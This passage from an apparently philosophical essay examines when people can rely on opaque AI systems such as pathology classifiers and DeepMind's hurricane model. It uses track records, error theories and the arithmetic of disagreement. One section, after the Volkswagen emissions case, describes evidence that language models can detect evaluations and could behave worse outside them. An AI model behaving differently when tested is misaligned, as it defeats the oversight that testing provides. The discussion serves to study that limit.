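An example from Koskinen shows that developers can sometimes guard against an error they cannot fully explain. In 2018 Tom Brown and other researchers described a small round patch of psychedelic colours that anyone could print and place in a scene. Image classifiers then labelled the scene a toaster, almost regardless of the lighting, the camera angle or the other objects in view. The researchers suspected that the patch was more conspicuous to a classifier than any real object, but the cause is still not entirely clear. Developers can still allow for the weakness, for instance by screening images for such patches.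 To do this they need to know when the fault appears, which is one half of an error theory, but not why.

Communities are better placed than individuals to find patterns in errors. If one hospital sees the same kind of error twice a year, the staff will probably put it down to bad luck. A hundred such hospitals that pooled their reports would have about 200 cases a year, and might see that most cases involved the same laboratory stain. They could then send slides with that stain to a pathologist, even if nobody knew why the neural network misread them.

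A community's ability to answer for errors depends on people continuing to check for them and using the results carefully. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, warns that scientists have a history of taking marks of credibility out of context and using them for purposes they do not suit. Lee thinks AI tools for evaluating research are especially prone to this misuse, and interest in them is growing partly because peer review lacks capacity. If a community hands its checking over to these tools, its trust may rest on another opaque source instead of on accountable people.

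Sometimes the pooled reports will contain nothing like the hospital's unexplained false "malignant". Withdrawing the system as a precaution would then leave patients dependent on the pathologist. If her error rate on these patients were 20%, she would make about 200 wrong diagnoses per 1,000, compared with about 50 for the system. Withdrawal would make sense only if the unexplained error were a sign that the system had become far less accurate than its record indicates, or that its mistakes did much more harm than hers.

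The hospital could instead keep the system and require a second biopsy before any operation. This would catch many false alarms but none of the cancers that the system classified as benign. The hospital could also compensate the patient, publish the case, and defend its decision to keep using the system, but it could not tell the next patient what caused the error or promise that it would not happen again.

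## What a track record can show

The system has a lower error rate than the pathologist across a mixed run of patients, but the next patient also belongs to many narrower groups. She might be over 70, her tissue might be inflamed, and her slide might come from a laboratory that uses an unusual stain. The system could have a different error rate for each of these groups and every combination of them.

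When the oncologist accepts the output, she is believing a computer, believing this particular network, and believing this network about inflamed tissue. All three descriptions are true, but their success rates might be 80%, 95% and 60%. Philosophers call the question of which description counts the generality problem. Process reliabilists have to answer it before they can say whether she is justified. An internalist who wants to use the track record as evidence faces much the same choice.

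### Measuring reliability close to the case

Even after choosing a description, a reliabilist has to decide which cases to count. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, notes that most reliabilists count every case in the actual world, and argues that this range is too wide. He imagines someone who cannot see a picture and believes whatever an image classifier reports about it. The classifier was right on more than 90% of its test pictures. But most possible arrangements of pixels are meaningless static, which classifiers mislabel because they usually have no way to answer "none of these". Classifiers can also fail on realistic pictures. When researchers rotated images of vehicles, a classifier got 97% of the possible poses wrong, and it labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough.

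If reliability were measured over every input a classifier could receive, hardly any classifier would be reliable, and nobody could form justified beliefs by relying on one. Buijsman thinks people clearly can, at least with the kinds of picture a classifier handles well, so he concludes that reliability must be measured over a smaller range of inputs. A critic of opaque systems may not accept that premise, but examples outside AI also support the conclusion. Some birds recognise a mate by beak colour alone, which works well where they live but would work badly in many other places.

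One could instead describe the process more narrowly, as "believing the classifier about upright vehicles". Buijsman replies that most solutions to the generality problem sort processes by what happens in the believer, such as the evidence she has or the mental steps she takes. These are the same whether the bus is upright or overturned, because she sees only the label. James Beebe's solution does divide processes by any factor that affects their success rate, but it sets no limit on how finely they can be divided. For example, someone who multiplies numbers by adding them gets 2 × 2 right and almost everything else wrong, yet "adding in order to multiply two by two" would count as a perfectly reliable process.

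Buijsman's own proposal limits the range of cases by output and by input. The limit on output keeps only the cases where the system gave the same kind of answer as in the case being judged, or should have given it. This can change the accuracy figure a good deal. Suppose that 100 of the hospital's 1,000 test slides were malignant, and that the system missed five of them and raised 45 false alarms. Its overall accuracy is 95%. But it answered "malignant" 140 times and was right 95 times, which is 68%. Adding the five cancers it missed, as Buijsman's limit requires, gives 95 right out of 145, or 66%. An oncologist who applied the 95% figure to a "malignant" result would overestimate its reliability.

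The limit on input then counts only cases similar to the actual one. Buijsman discusses programs that classified people's gender from photographs and were about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group with the worst results. On his proposal, a user could be justified in believing the output for a white man's face but not for someone else's, even though the program and the user's reasoning were the same. That seems right. He also requires that the reliability not be an accident, and the training data can explain why it isn't, because most of the faces in it were white men's.

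Buijsman leaves several questions open and acknowledges most of them. He does not fully explain when reliability is accidental, and he does not say what period to count over or whether worse errors should weigh more. The range has to be large enough to exclude the trick with 2 × 2 and small enough to exclude static, but he gives no rule for choosing a size between those extremes.

It is also unclear what makes two inputs similar. One measure he cites adds up the differences between them, variable by variable, after dividing each difference by how much that variable usually varies:

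distance(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / (typical spread of variable k)

This is sensible for loan applications, where the variables are things like age and income, but it works less well for pathology slides. Moving the tissue slightly changes almost every pixel but has no medical significance, while changing a single pixel can sometimes reverse a classifier's answer. A range of cases that looks uniform to a pathologist may therefore include cases that the network handles very differently.

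### When most of the errors fall in a small group

Suppose a network judges 10,000 slides. On 9,800 ordinary slides it is 99.5% accurate, so it makes 49 errors. The other 200 show a rare tumour, and it gets half of them wrong, which adds 100 errors. Overall it is right on 9,851 slides, or 98.5%, but the rare tumour accounts for about two thirds of the errors and only 2% of the slides. The 98.5% figure is true, but it is of no use to a patient with the rare tumour, because the network is right on only half of the slides like hers.

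If staff can identify those 200 slides, they can reduce the errors by giving them to a pathologist, without looking inside the network. A pathologist who is right on 80% of the slides would make 40 errors instead of the network's 100, and the total would fall from 149 to 89. This would be true even if her overall accuracy was far below the network's.

But staff first have to discover that the group exists. A test of 1,000 slides would include only about 20 with the rare tumour, and the network would get about ten of those wrong. With so few cases, its true accuracy on the tumour could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Staff who search through many groups will also find some that look bad by chance. If the network is equally accurate on 20 groups, and staff check each one with a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰,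 or about 64%. A narrower group of cases is more relevant to the patient, but the hospital will have less evidence about it.

### How much a clean record proves

Even a perfect record supports less than people tend to assume. Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one trial, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

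(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a record of n trials without a failure puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the bound is about 1%. A single failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. A bound of one in a million needs about three million clean trials. A system with a failure rate above the bound would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time, but this does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound.

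The testing required becomes infeasible for the most demanding uses. A common target for catastrophic failures in airliners is no more than one per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, testers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also argued that testers could not get around the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program so that one could cover for another. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 runs would fail together only once in a million runs if their failures were independent. But experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and nobody could establish independence at such low rates without another infeasible amount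 of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking how confident a clean record should make someone who began with no particular opinion. Under the simplest model of that initial ignorance, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. Anyone confident that it will last another billion hours must get nearly all of that confidence from something other than its record, such as knowledge of its design. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such knowledge could support so much confidence.

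Their arguments do not count against more ordinary claims. If the hospital's system made 50 errors on 1,000 representative slides, its error rate is probably between about 4% and 6.5%, an estimate good enough for many decisions. But the same test could easily miss the rare but serious errors that worried Humphreys, since a fault that occurs once in 10,000 slides has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000.

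### When the record misleads

This arithmetic assumes that future cases resemble the tested ones. Engineers call it "concept drift" when the patterns a system learned stop holding. Buijsman's examples come from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Programs that predicted product demand had worked well until people began buying far more face masks and hand gel. Fraud detection programs had treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but now many honest customers were buying it. The old records were accurate, but they described shopping habits that had disappeared within weeks.

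A hospital can guard against this by tracking recent results separately. If the system's error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, staff would expect about ten errors in the next 100 slides. A system still at 5% would make ten or more only about 3% of the time. Staff should therefore usually be able to detect the change within a few hundred slides, if they learn the true diagnoses soon enough.

Errors that no person would make raise a different difficulty. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, call an error strange if it comes from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if the answer would strike them as radically wrong. In a famous case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Such errors also happen without tampering. Buijsman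 mentions a dragonfly on a yellow shovel that was labelled a banana.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the number of correct answers is not all that matters when comparing two sources. They imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and an AI system that is right in 990, and who disagree about whether a patient is eligible for chemotherapy. By the counts alone, the AI's answer is better justified. But people who judge a human expert's record also draw, without noticing, on their familiarity with human mistakes, and they have no similar familiarity with the mistakes of a neural network.

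This is a good reason for caution about unfamiliar cases, since it is hard to guess which untested inputs will resemble the failures. It is a weaker reason when new patients come from the same population as the test patients, because the AI's ten errors in 1,000 already include any strange ones. The objection is also stronger for some systems than for others. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that a system with only two possible answers, like the biopsy system, can make a radical mistake. A system that chooses among hundreds of brain diseases could make one, such as diagnosing meningitis in someone with a tumour.

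One possible rule would forbid using any model that could ever give an answer more than a set distance from the truth. No finite number of tests can show that a model meets this standard. The rule might also lead hospitals to replace an accurate model with a less accurate one whose mistakes look more human, which would leave patients worse off.

A track record is least informative when a system behaves differently under test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had put software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the pollution controls only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI system might pick up a similar habit if it was trained to meet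 standards mostly in situations that looked like tests. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though less well than people could. A model that can recognize tests could behave worse outside them, though the ability doesn't prove that it does.

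More testing of the same kind does not help if the system detects the tests and never fails when it does. It will pass every test however often it fails in use, just as Roxanne's gauge was bound to match its own readings, so three million clean trials would be no better evidence than three. Testers need results from ordinary use, or from tests that the system cannot distinguish from ordinary use.

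### A record worth relying on

Weather forecasters avoid this problem because they score the same forecasts they use. This is partly why Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) began using in 2025, is probably the best real case for relying on a track record. Conventional models solve the equations of atmospheric physics, while DeepMind's model applies patterns it learned from past weather and storms to current conditions. In *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compares such models to a black box and says that forecasters do not know why the models get a forecast right or wrong. Google DeepMind announced in *WeatherNext* (2026) that it was making the model open source, but being able to read the numbers inside a network does not explain its forecasts.

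The NHC came to rely on the model in stages. Norcross writes in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that forecasters first ran it on past storms. It did so well that the NHC decided to consider its forecasts alongside those of many other models during the 2025 season. By the time Hurricane Melissa formed that October, the NHC trusted the model enough to forecast a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest kind. The live season was better evidence than the trial on past storms, because nobody can adjust a model to fit storms that have not happened yet.

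The NHC issues a forecast every six hours for each active storm, looking up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare each forecast with a reconstruction of what the storm did, and they compare models only on forecasts made at the same times. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give these average errors for 2025:

| Forecast | DeepMind | Official |
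|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, 3 days ahead | 66.5 nautical miles | 81.4 nautical miles |
| Atlantic position, 5 days ahead | 173.1 nautical miles | 168.5 nautical miles |
| Eastern Pacific position, 3 days ahead | 45.3 nautical miles | 52.6 nautical miles |
| Eastern Pacific position, 5 days ahead | 87.3 nautical miles | 111.9 nautical miles |
| Atlantic wind speed, 3 days ahead | 14.6 knots | 14.6 knots |
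| Atlantic wind speed, 5 days ahead | 21.9 knots | 20.4 knots |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 3 days ahead | 12.9 knots | 10.5 knots |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 5 days ahead | 16.7 knots | 14.2 knots |

To allow for the fact that some storms are easier to predict than others, the NHC also compares each error with that of a simple baseline, which uses only a storm's current motion and the usual behaviour of past storms:

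skill = 100% × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For Atlantic positions three days ahead, the baseline error was 293.5 nautical miles. DeepMind's error was about 77% smaller than the baseline, and the official forecast's was about 72% smaller.

The table shows the generality problem. DeepMind's model was clearly better than the official forecast at predicting where eastern Pacific storms would be in five days, and clearly worse at predicting how strong they would be. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. For Atlantic positions over 2023 to 2025, it did surpass every model with three years of results. DeepMind's model was not among them, and the official forecast did not surpass it at three days in 2025.

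The model did even better on position in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports results up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's position errors at five days were as much as 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, and its wind speed errors were about the same as theirs. But a model can be much more reliable for one output than for another. In 2025, a rival AI model from the European weather centre was also very good at predicting where storms would go, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than simple averages from past storms.

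The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 2025 comparison included 103 three-day Atlantic forecasts, but they came from at most 11 named storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share their errors. Even if the model had made no disastrous forecast for any of the 11, its chance of making one for a given storm, p, could still be as high as about 24%, or nearly one storm in four. That is the 95% upper bound, found by solving (1 − p)¹¹ = 0.05. The scoring also leaves out forecasts for times when the storm was no longer a tropical cyclone.

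### Why fast feedback helps

Even so, the NHC's record is far more informative than any that most hospitals could compile. Forecasters learn where the storm went within five days, whatever the forecast was, whereas a hospital may never follow up a "benign" result. Satellites and aircraft observe the storm independently of the model, so checking its forecasts does not depend on DeepMind. Forecasters also measure errors in miles and knots, which gives them more information about each forecast than marking it right or wrong would.

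Fast feedback also matters because records go out of date. Lowry told Meszaros that developers update AI models within months or even weeks, but conventional models once a year at best. After a large update, last season's record partly describes a different model. The best-performing model often changes from one season to the next, as Cangialosi shows in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*. Forecasters can start scoring a new version as soon as the next storm forms. A hospital that waits two years to learn whether its "benign" results were correct might never have a useful record of the version it is using.

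### When the model departs from the others

Forecasters do not automatically adopt DeepMind's forecast when it disagrees with other models, despite its very good record. The NHC's Dan Brown explains in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) that a single model's forecast can change greatly from one run to the next. Specialists judge which models best capture a particular storm and blend them. In 2026 the NHC also added DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine the forecasts of several models. Hogsett says AI and physical models make different types of errors. This makes blending more useful, since one model's error may partly cancel another's.

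In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted the western Florida Panhandle. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) describes how the NHC moved its forecast east on 7 October, but not as far east as DeepMind's. Two days later Isaias came ashore near Destin, in the Panhandle. DeepMind's model had predicted the location correctly, though according to Meszaros the NHC's blend predicted the storm's strength better.

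Caution can also delay a correct forecast. In September 2025, the NHC put the chance that a disturbance in the Atlantic would become a tropical cyclone as high as 90%. Then some of the most reliable models, led by DeepMind's, stopped predicting one. Local 10's *Forecast Falter* (2025) reports that the other models followed by late Friday, that the NHC was rapidly cutting its odds by Saturday, and that the disturbance never became a cyclone. Forecasters who had trusted DeepMind's record alone would have been right about a day earlier. But on Friday morning, forecasters could not tell whether the sudden change was correct or one of the swings that Brown describes.

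The NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady, because officials cannot reverse evacuation decisions every six hours. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecast had the smallest average position error of any, including the official one. But its predicted track shifted erratically, while the official track moved gradually east. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief who compiled the scores, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

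## What to believe when a reliable source is contradicted

When their models disagree, hurricane forecasters can draw a track between the predicted ones. The oncologist can't compromise between the two verdicts in this way, because the tissue is either malignant or benign and one of the verdicts is wrong. But the two success rates help her work out how confident to be in the system's verdict.

### The arithmetic of a disagreement

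Call the source's accuracy a and the dissenter's accuracy d. On a yes-or-no question they disagree only when exactly one of them is right. Suppose that their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. The source is then right and the dissenter wrong in a share a(1 − d) of all cases, and the reverse happens in a share (1 − a)d. Suppose also that the prior odds are even, meaning that before anyone examined the slide it was as likely to be malignant as benign. Given that the two disagree, the chance that the source is right is

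a(1 − d) / [a(1 − d) + (1 − a)d]

For the system and the pathologist, a is 0.95 and d is 0.80. The numerator is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19, and the other term in the denominator is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. When the two disagree, the probability that the system is right is therefore 0.19/0.23, or about 83%.

The pathologist's dissent thus lowers the chance that the system is right from 95% to 83%, but the system is still much more likely to be right than the pathologist. A reliabilist can therefore respond to dissent without tracing any errors, by combining the success rates of the system and the dissenter. The formula also gives no weight to worthless dissent. A visitor who is right half the time leaves the figure at 95%, while a dissenter as accurate as the system lowers it to 50%.

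The assumption of even prior odds can determine which source to believe. Suppose again that only 100 of the hospital's 1,000 slides are malignant. The system will output "malignant" and the pathologist will say "benign" on 19 malignant slides (100 × 0.95 × 0.20) and 36 benign ones (900 × 0.05 × 0.80), so the system is right in only 19 of these 55 disputes, or about 35%. If the oncologist's patient comes from a group like this one, the pathologist is therefore probably right, even though she errs four times as often as the machine. When the verdicts are reversed, the system is right 171 times in 175, or about 98%. The 83% is the average over all 230 disputes.

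Screening shows the same effect on a larger scale, because very few of the women who attend have cancer. In a German screening programme, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, had two radiologists and an AI system examine the mammograms of 15,356 women separately. The AI detected 102 of the 115 cancers that came to light, and the average radiologist 88. Their totals imply the following:

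| Who flagged the mammogram | Mammograms | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 861 | 10 |
| One or both radiologists only | 1,041 | 13 |
| AI and at least one radiologist | 362 | 92 |

About 1 in 100 women flagged by only one side had cancer, compared with about 1 in 4 flagged by both. The true number of cancers may be higher, because women who weren't called back had no further tests. The AI detected more cancers than the average radiologist, but knowing that would have been a poor guide to those 861 mammograms without also knowing how rare cancer was.

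### What an error theory adds

The 83% is also an average over different kinds of tissue. If the system is only 60% accurate on inflamed tissue, and this slide shows inflammation, the formula gives the system a 0.12/0.44, or about 27%, chance of being right. The pathologist is now much more likely to be right than the system, even though she has said nothing new.

Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 slides show inflammation, that the system makes 40 of its 50 errors on those slides, and that the pathologist is 80% accurate on every kind of slide. Then 44 of the 230 disputes concern inflamed tissue, and the system is right in 12 of them. The other 186 concern ordinary tissue, and the system is right in 178. An oncologist with no theory of the system's errors has to treat all the disputes alike, so her best option is to side with the system every time, which leaves its 50 errors in place. An oncologist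 who knows that the system does worse on inflamed slides can side with the pathologist on those and with the system on the rest. That leaves 20 errors on the inflamed slides and ten elsewhere, so the error rate falls from 5% to 3% without further tests.

Resolving every dispute correctly, perhaps through second biopsies, would do better still. The system and the pathologist agree on ten slides where both are wrong. The system's other 40 errors are all among the 230 disputed slides, so roughly a quarter of the slides contain four fifths of its mistakes. If the hospital could find out who was right each time, the error rate would fall from 5% to 1%. Under the formula, the oncologist should side with the system, and for a single patient that may be the best option available. But a hospital that does so in every case and looks no further would still have a 5% error rate.

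A single resolved dispute, like Simpson's counterexample, shows that something is wrong but not why. People can find a pattern across many resolved disputes. In this example, 32 of the 40 errors would involve inflamed tissue, and somebody would probably notice. Dissent can therefore help people build the error theory they lacked when the dissent began, even if nobody ever looks inside the network.

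Real error theories of this kind are still rough, and studies differ on whether AI or doctors are better at detecting small tumours. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) examined 26 breast cancers that either only the AI or only the human readers had detected. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. In the German study, however, the AI detected 36 of the 39 smallest invasive tumours, while the average radiologist detected 28. The results may differ because the software differed or because the numbers are small. A doctor who applies an error theory about one system to another could defer to the AI in the wrong cases.

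### Shared errors and private evidence

People and machines often find the same cases hard, which breaks the assumption that their errors are independent. Suppose the pathologist also misreads 40 of the 50 slides that the system gets wrong. She then errs alone on 160 slides and the system errs alone on ten, so the system is right in 160 of 170 disputes, or 94%. Shared errors therefore make the source more likely to be right when someone contradicts it. They also make contradictions less useful for finding its errors. Resolving all 170 disputes would correct only ten errors and leave the system's error rate at 4%, because the other 40 errors are on slides where she and the system agree.

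When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, the more accurate one is right more often, even if they share some errors, because shared errors reduce the number each makes alone by the same amount. Private evidence, meaning information that only one party has, can reverse this in particular cases. If the pathologist has read something in the patient's notes that bears on the slide, her usual 80% accuracy no longer applies. If her accuracy on such cases is 97% and the system's is still 95%, the formula gives the system only a 37% chance of being right when they disagree.

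Doctors do have evidence of this kind, even where a simple score beats them. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, such as blood pressure and pulse. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been the correct decision 79% of the time, while the doctors' own decisions were correct 55% of the time. (The doctors were deliberately cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who went on to need urgent treatment or to have some other bad outcome, and the rule would have admitted 73%.)

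Alur and colleagues then took 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts and asked what would happen if each pair swapped decisions. In most pairs the swap would not have changed accuracy, but it would have made the decisions less accurate in 42 pairs and more accurate in only two. If the doctors had been guessing between patients with the same score, those two numbers should have been about equal. The doctors must have been using something outside the score. One candidate is whether the patient takes blood thinners, which the score leaves out. An algorithm that uses only those nine facts could not replace that knowledge, however accurate it became.

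Each party's confidence is an unsafe guide to settling a dispute, even though a hesitant "benign" might seem to deserve less weight than a firm one. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025), an AI model labelled three samples of precancerous tissue as cancer. The pathologists corrected all three labels, including two to which the model had assigned high confidence.

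Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the problem is general. They assume that each party is calibrated, so that exactly 90% of the cases where it reports 90% turn out as it expects. Any fixed rule for turning the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the more confident party, will then do worse in some situations than the *least* accurate party, unless it always defers to the same one. The only exception a rule that defers to one party can make is to follow another party who is completely certain, since a calibrated party is never wrong when certain.

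Suppose two doctors judge 150 slides. They disagree on 20, and each time one is 90% sure of her answer and the other is 80% sure of the opposite. Each doctor is the more confident one on ten of these slides, and the more confident doctor is always wrong. They agree on the other 130. Both are 90% sure on 90 of those and always right, and both are 80% sure on the remaining 40 and right on 30. Over all 150 slides, each doctor is perfectly calibrated and gives 130 right answers, but following the more confident doctor gives only 120. When either doctor is 90% sure, she is right 90% of the time overall but never when the other disagrees.

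Peng and colleagues conclude that, to do reliably better, people need either independent errors or data on how the two parties' answers are related. The hospital has neither, since nobody has compared the system and the pathologist on the same slides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives an example of such data. Janice and Danny often get different answers to their mathematics homework, and they know that when this happens, she has been right 40% of the time, he has been right 40%, and both have been wrong 20%. They can use this record to judge their next disagreement without a formula or any assumption about independence. A hospital could compile the same kind of record by writing down both verdicts on every slide before anyone resolves a difference.

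### When one may say that the other party erred

Unlike the onlooker considered so far, the pathologist is one of the two parties and has already reached a view. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) illustrates this position with a restaurant bill. Two friends calculate each diner's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have always been equally good at such sums, and neither is more tired or distracted than the other. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident and regard the two answers as about equally likely to be right.

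The first friend needs a reason to blame the second that doesn't depend on her own calculation. She can't argue that the second must have made a mistake because the answer is $43, since that is the calculation in dispute. She would have an independent reason if, for example, the second friend's answer were $450, which is more than the whole table's bill.

By this standard, the pathologist can't dismiss the system's output merely because the tissue looks benign to her. She can dismiss it if she knows that the system often mistakes inflamed tissue for cancer, since that knowledge doesn't depend on her diagnosis of this slide. Such an error theory gives her the independent reason that Christensen requires. She can't get such a reason from the output alone, because "malignant" is never absurd in the way that $450 is. The two friends can also check the sum together and find the mistake, which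 the pathologist and the system cannot do.

In *Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Coherent Error Attribution*, Tebben (2013) is more willing to let people keep their own views. He concludes that a person should usually do so after a single disagreement with one epistemic peer, someone with the same evidence and equal ability to reason from it. When two peers disagree, at least one has reasoned badly. Each time a person decides that the bad reasoning was her own, she gains a little evidence that she reasons badly in general. If she did this often enough, she would have to distrust all her judgements, including the judgement that she was unreliable, which is incoherent. Blaming a peer once does not carry this risk.

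Repeated disagreement is different, and should make a person less sure of his views. In Tebben's illustration, Adam starts out 80% confident in his own judgement and regards Katie as his peer. They disagree about several things, and each time he decides that she is wrong. Eventually he has to conclude that she was never his peer, but that means he misjudged her, which counts against his own judgement too. His confidence in himself falls by a tenth to 72%, and after another disagreement to 64.8%. If he keeps blaming Katie, he will lose his grounds for thinking that he was right in the first place. A person should also become less sure when many peers independently agree that she is wrong, since it is more likely that she is tired than that they all are.

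Tebben's argument is persuasive for repeated disagreements but weaker for single ones. Tebben grants that one slip is very weak evidence of general unreliability, so a person can coherently admit to one now and then. She can also become less confident without deciding that the mistake was hers, because she may be unsure whose it was. If both parties are equally accurate, their errors are independent and the prior odds are even, the formula gives a 50% chance that the mistake was hers, however accurate they are. Tebben gives no reason to think that the person asking is the more accurate one.

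Tebben also sets aside the case that matters most here, because his argument concerns failures of reasoning. Mary can reliably tell ravens from crows on sight, but she does not reason from evidence and has no idea how she does it. Laura knows this but disagrees with her about a particular bird. Tebben thinks Mary's opinion may well oblige Laura to reconsider. An opaque network is much like Mary. If its output is wrong, nobody has to accuse anyone of irrationality, and Laura and the pathologist can rely on the arithmetic.

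### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

If the system is usually right when the two disagree, perhaps the pathologist should stop weighing her own opinion. Linda Zagzebski defended a similar view, called preemption, in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On this view, when a person recognises someone as an authority on a question, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons, not be added to them. For example, a patient who learns her doctor's diagnosis should not average it with her own guess from her symptoms.

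The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which Zagzebski adapted from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. If an authority is right more often than a person is, the person will be right most often by always adopting the authority's view. Suppose, for example, the pathologist overrules the system in 100 of the 230 disputes, picked at random. She corrects about 17 errors and introduces about 83, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 88%.

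The argument is sound if she picks at random when to depart from the authority. It fails if she can pick disputes in which she is right more than half the time, as she could with inflamed tissue. No one can tell from the authority's overall record whether she has this ability, and people who overrule an authority usually think they have it. That is a good reason for suspicion, but she could still have the ability.

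The rival position is the total-evidence view, which holds that people should treat an authority's opinion as a weighty reason and combine it with the rest of what they know. The disagreement formula does this by combining both verdicts. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) defends a version of this view for AI systems. He accepts that some systems are reliable enough to count as authorities, but objects to the consequences of preemption. Users may assume from a system's good record that it has already considered everything they know. Opaque systems also show no hesitation or bad reasoning that might alert users to a failure. And a doctor who replaces her reasons with an opaque verdict gets no new reasons in return.

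The last complaint resembles Hila's worry about lost understanding. A preemptionist can again reply that someone who understands less may still have better grounds for her belief.

Lange's own rule is that the user should defer by default, and withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the range for which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
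- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

None of the four requires anyone to trace an error to the step that produced it, but they require different amounts of knowledge about the source. The first requires a clear statement of where people tested the system, and someone to notice when a case falls outside it. The second requires records broken down by type of case. The third requires only success rates, which makes it easy to use but crude. A pathologist who is right 80% of the time is probably not "comparably reliable" to a system that is right 95% of the time, so her dissent alone would not stop the oncologist from deferring to the system. Yet it should lower the oncologist's confidence in the system's answer to 83%, or to 35% if only one slide in ten is malignant.

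The fourth condition comes closest to requiring transparency. An emergency doctor can see that blood thinners are not among the nine facts in the bleeding score. The pathologist knows that the network received the slide but not the patient's notes, so she can treat anything in the notes as new. But the inflammation is on the slide, and she can't tell whether the network took account of it. For that she needs to know what the network responds to, or at least how it has performed on inflamed tissue.

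Lange's rule is also closer to preemption than its name suggests. A preemptionist can agree that an authority has standing only in its own field and loses it if it proves biased. When none of the four conditions applies, Lange has the user defer to the system, as Zagzebski would. When one does apply, he allows the user to weigh her own reasons against the system's verdict or run the system again with the new information, but he doesn't say how to do the weighing.

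He also worries that experts who always defer may lose the skill to notice when the system is wrong. Even if the pathologist keeps this skill, the hospital will see no disputes if she adopts the system's verdict before recording her own, and the 40 errors her dissent could have exposed will remain hidden. A preemptionist can avoid this by separating what she reports from what she believes. The pathologist could record "benign" as her independent opinion and still believe the system is probably right.

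### Disagreements with a known outcome

These views can be tested with recent studies in which doctors and an AI disagreed and both were later scored against a reference diagnosis. The closest match to the invented case is *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026). Three professors of otology classified 100 images of eardrums as showing one of two diseases or neither. Three months later they repeated the task with an AI's answers, but without confidence scores or explanations. The AI was right on 95% of the images, and the professors' first answers were right 78.7% of the time.

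The professors' first answers differed from the AI's in 76 of 300 readings. The totals imply that the AI was right in 61 or 62 of these, or just over 80%. The formula predicts about 73 disagreements, with the AI right in about 84% of them. This is very close, given that the formula assumes two possible answers and the professors had three.

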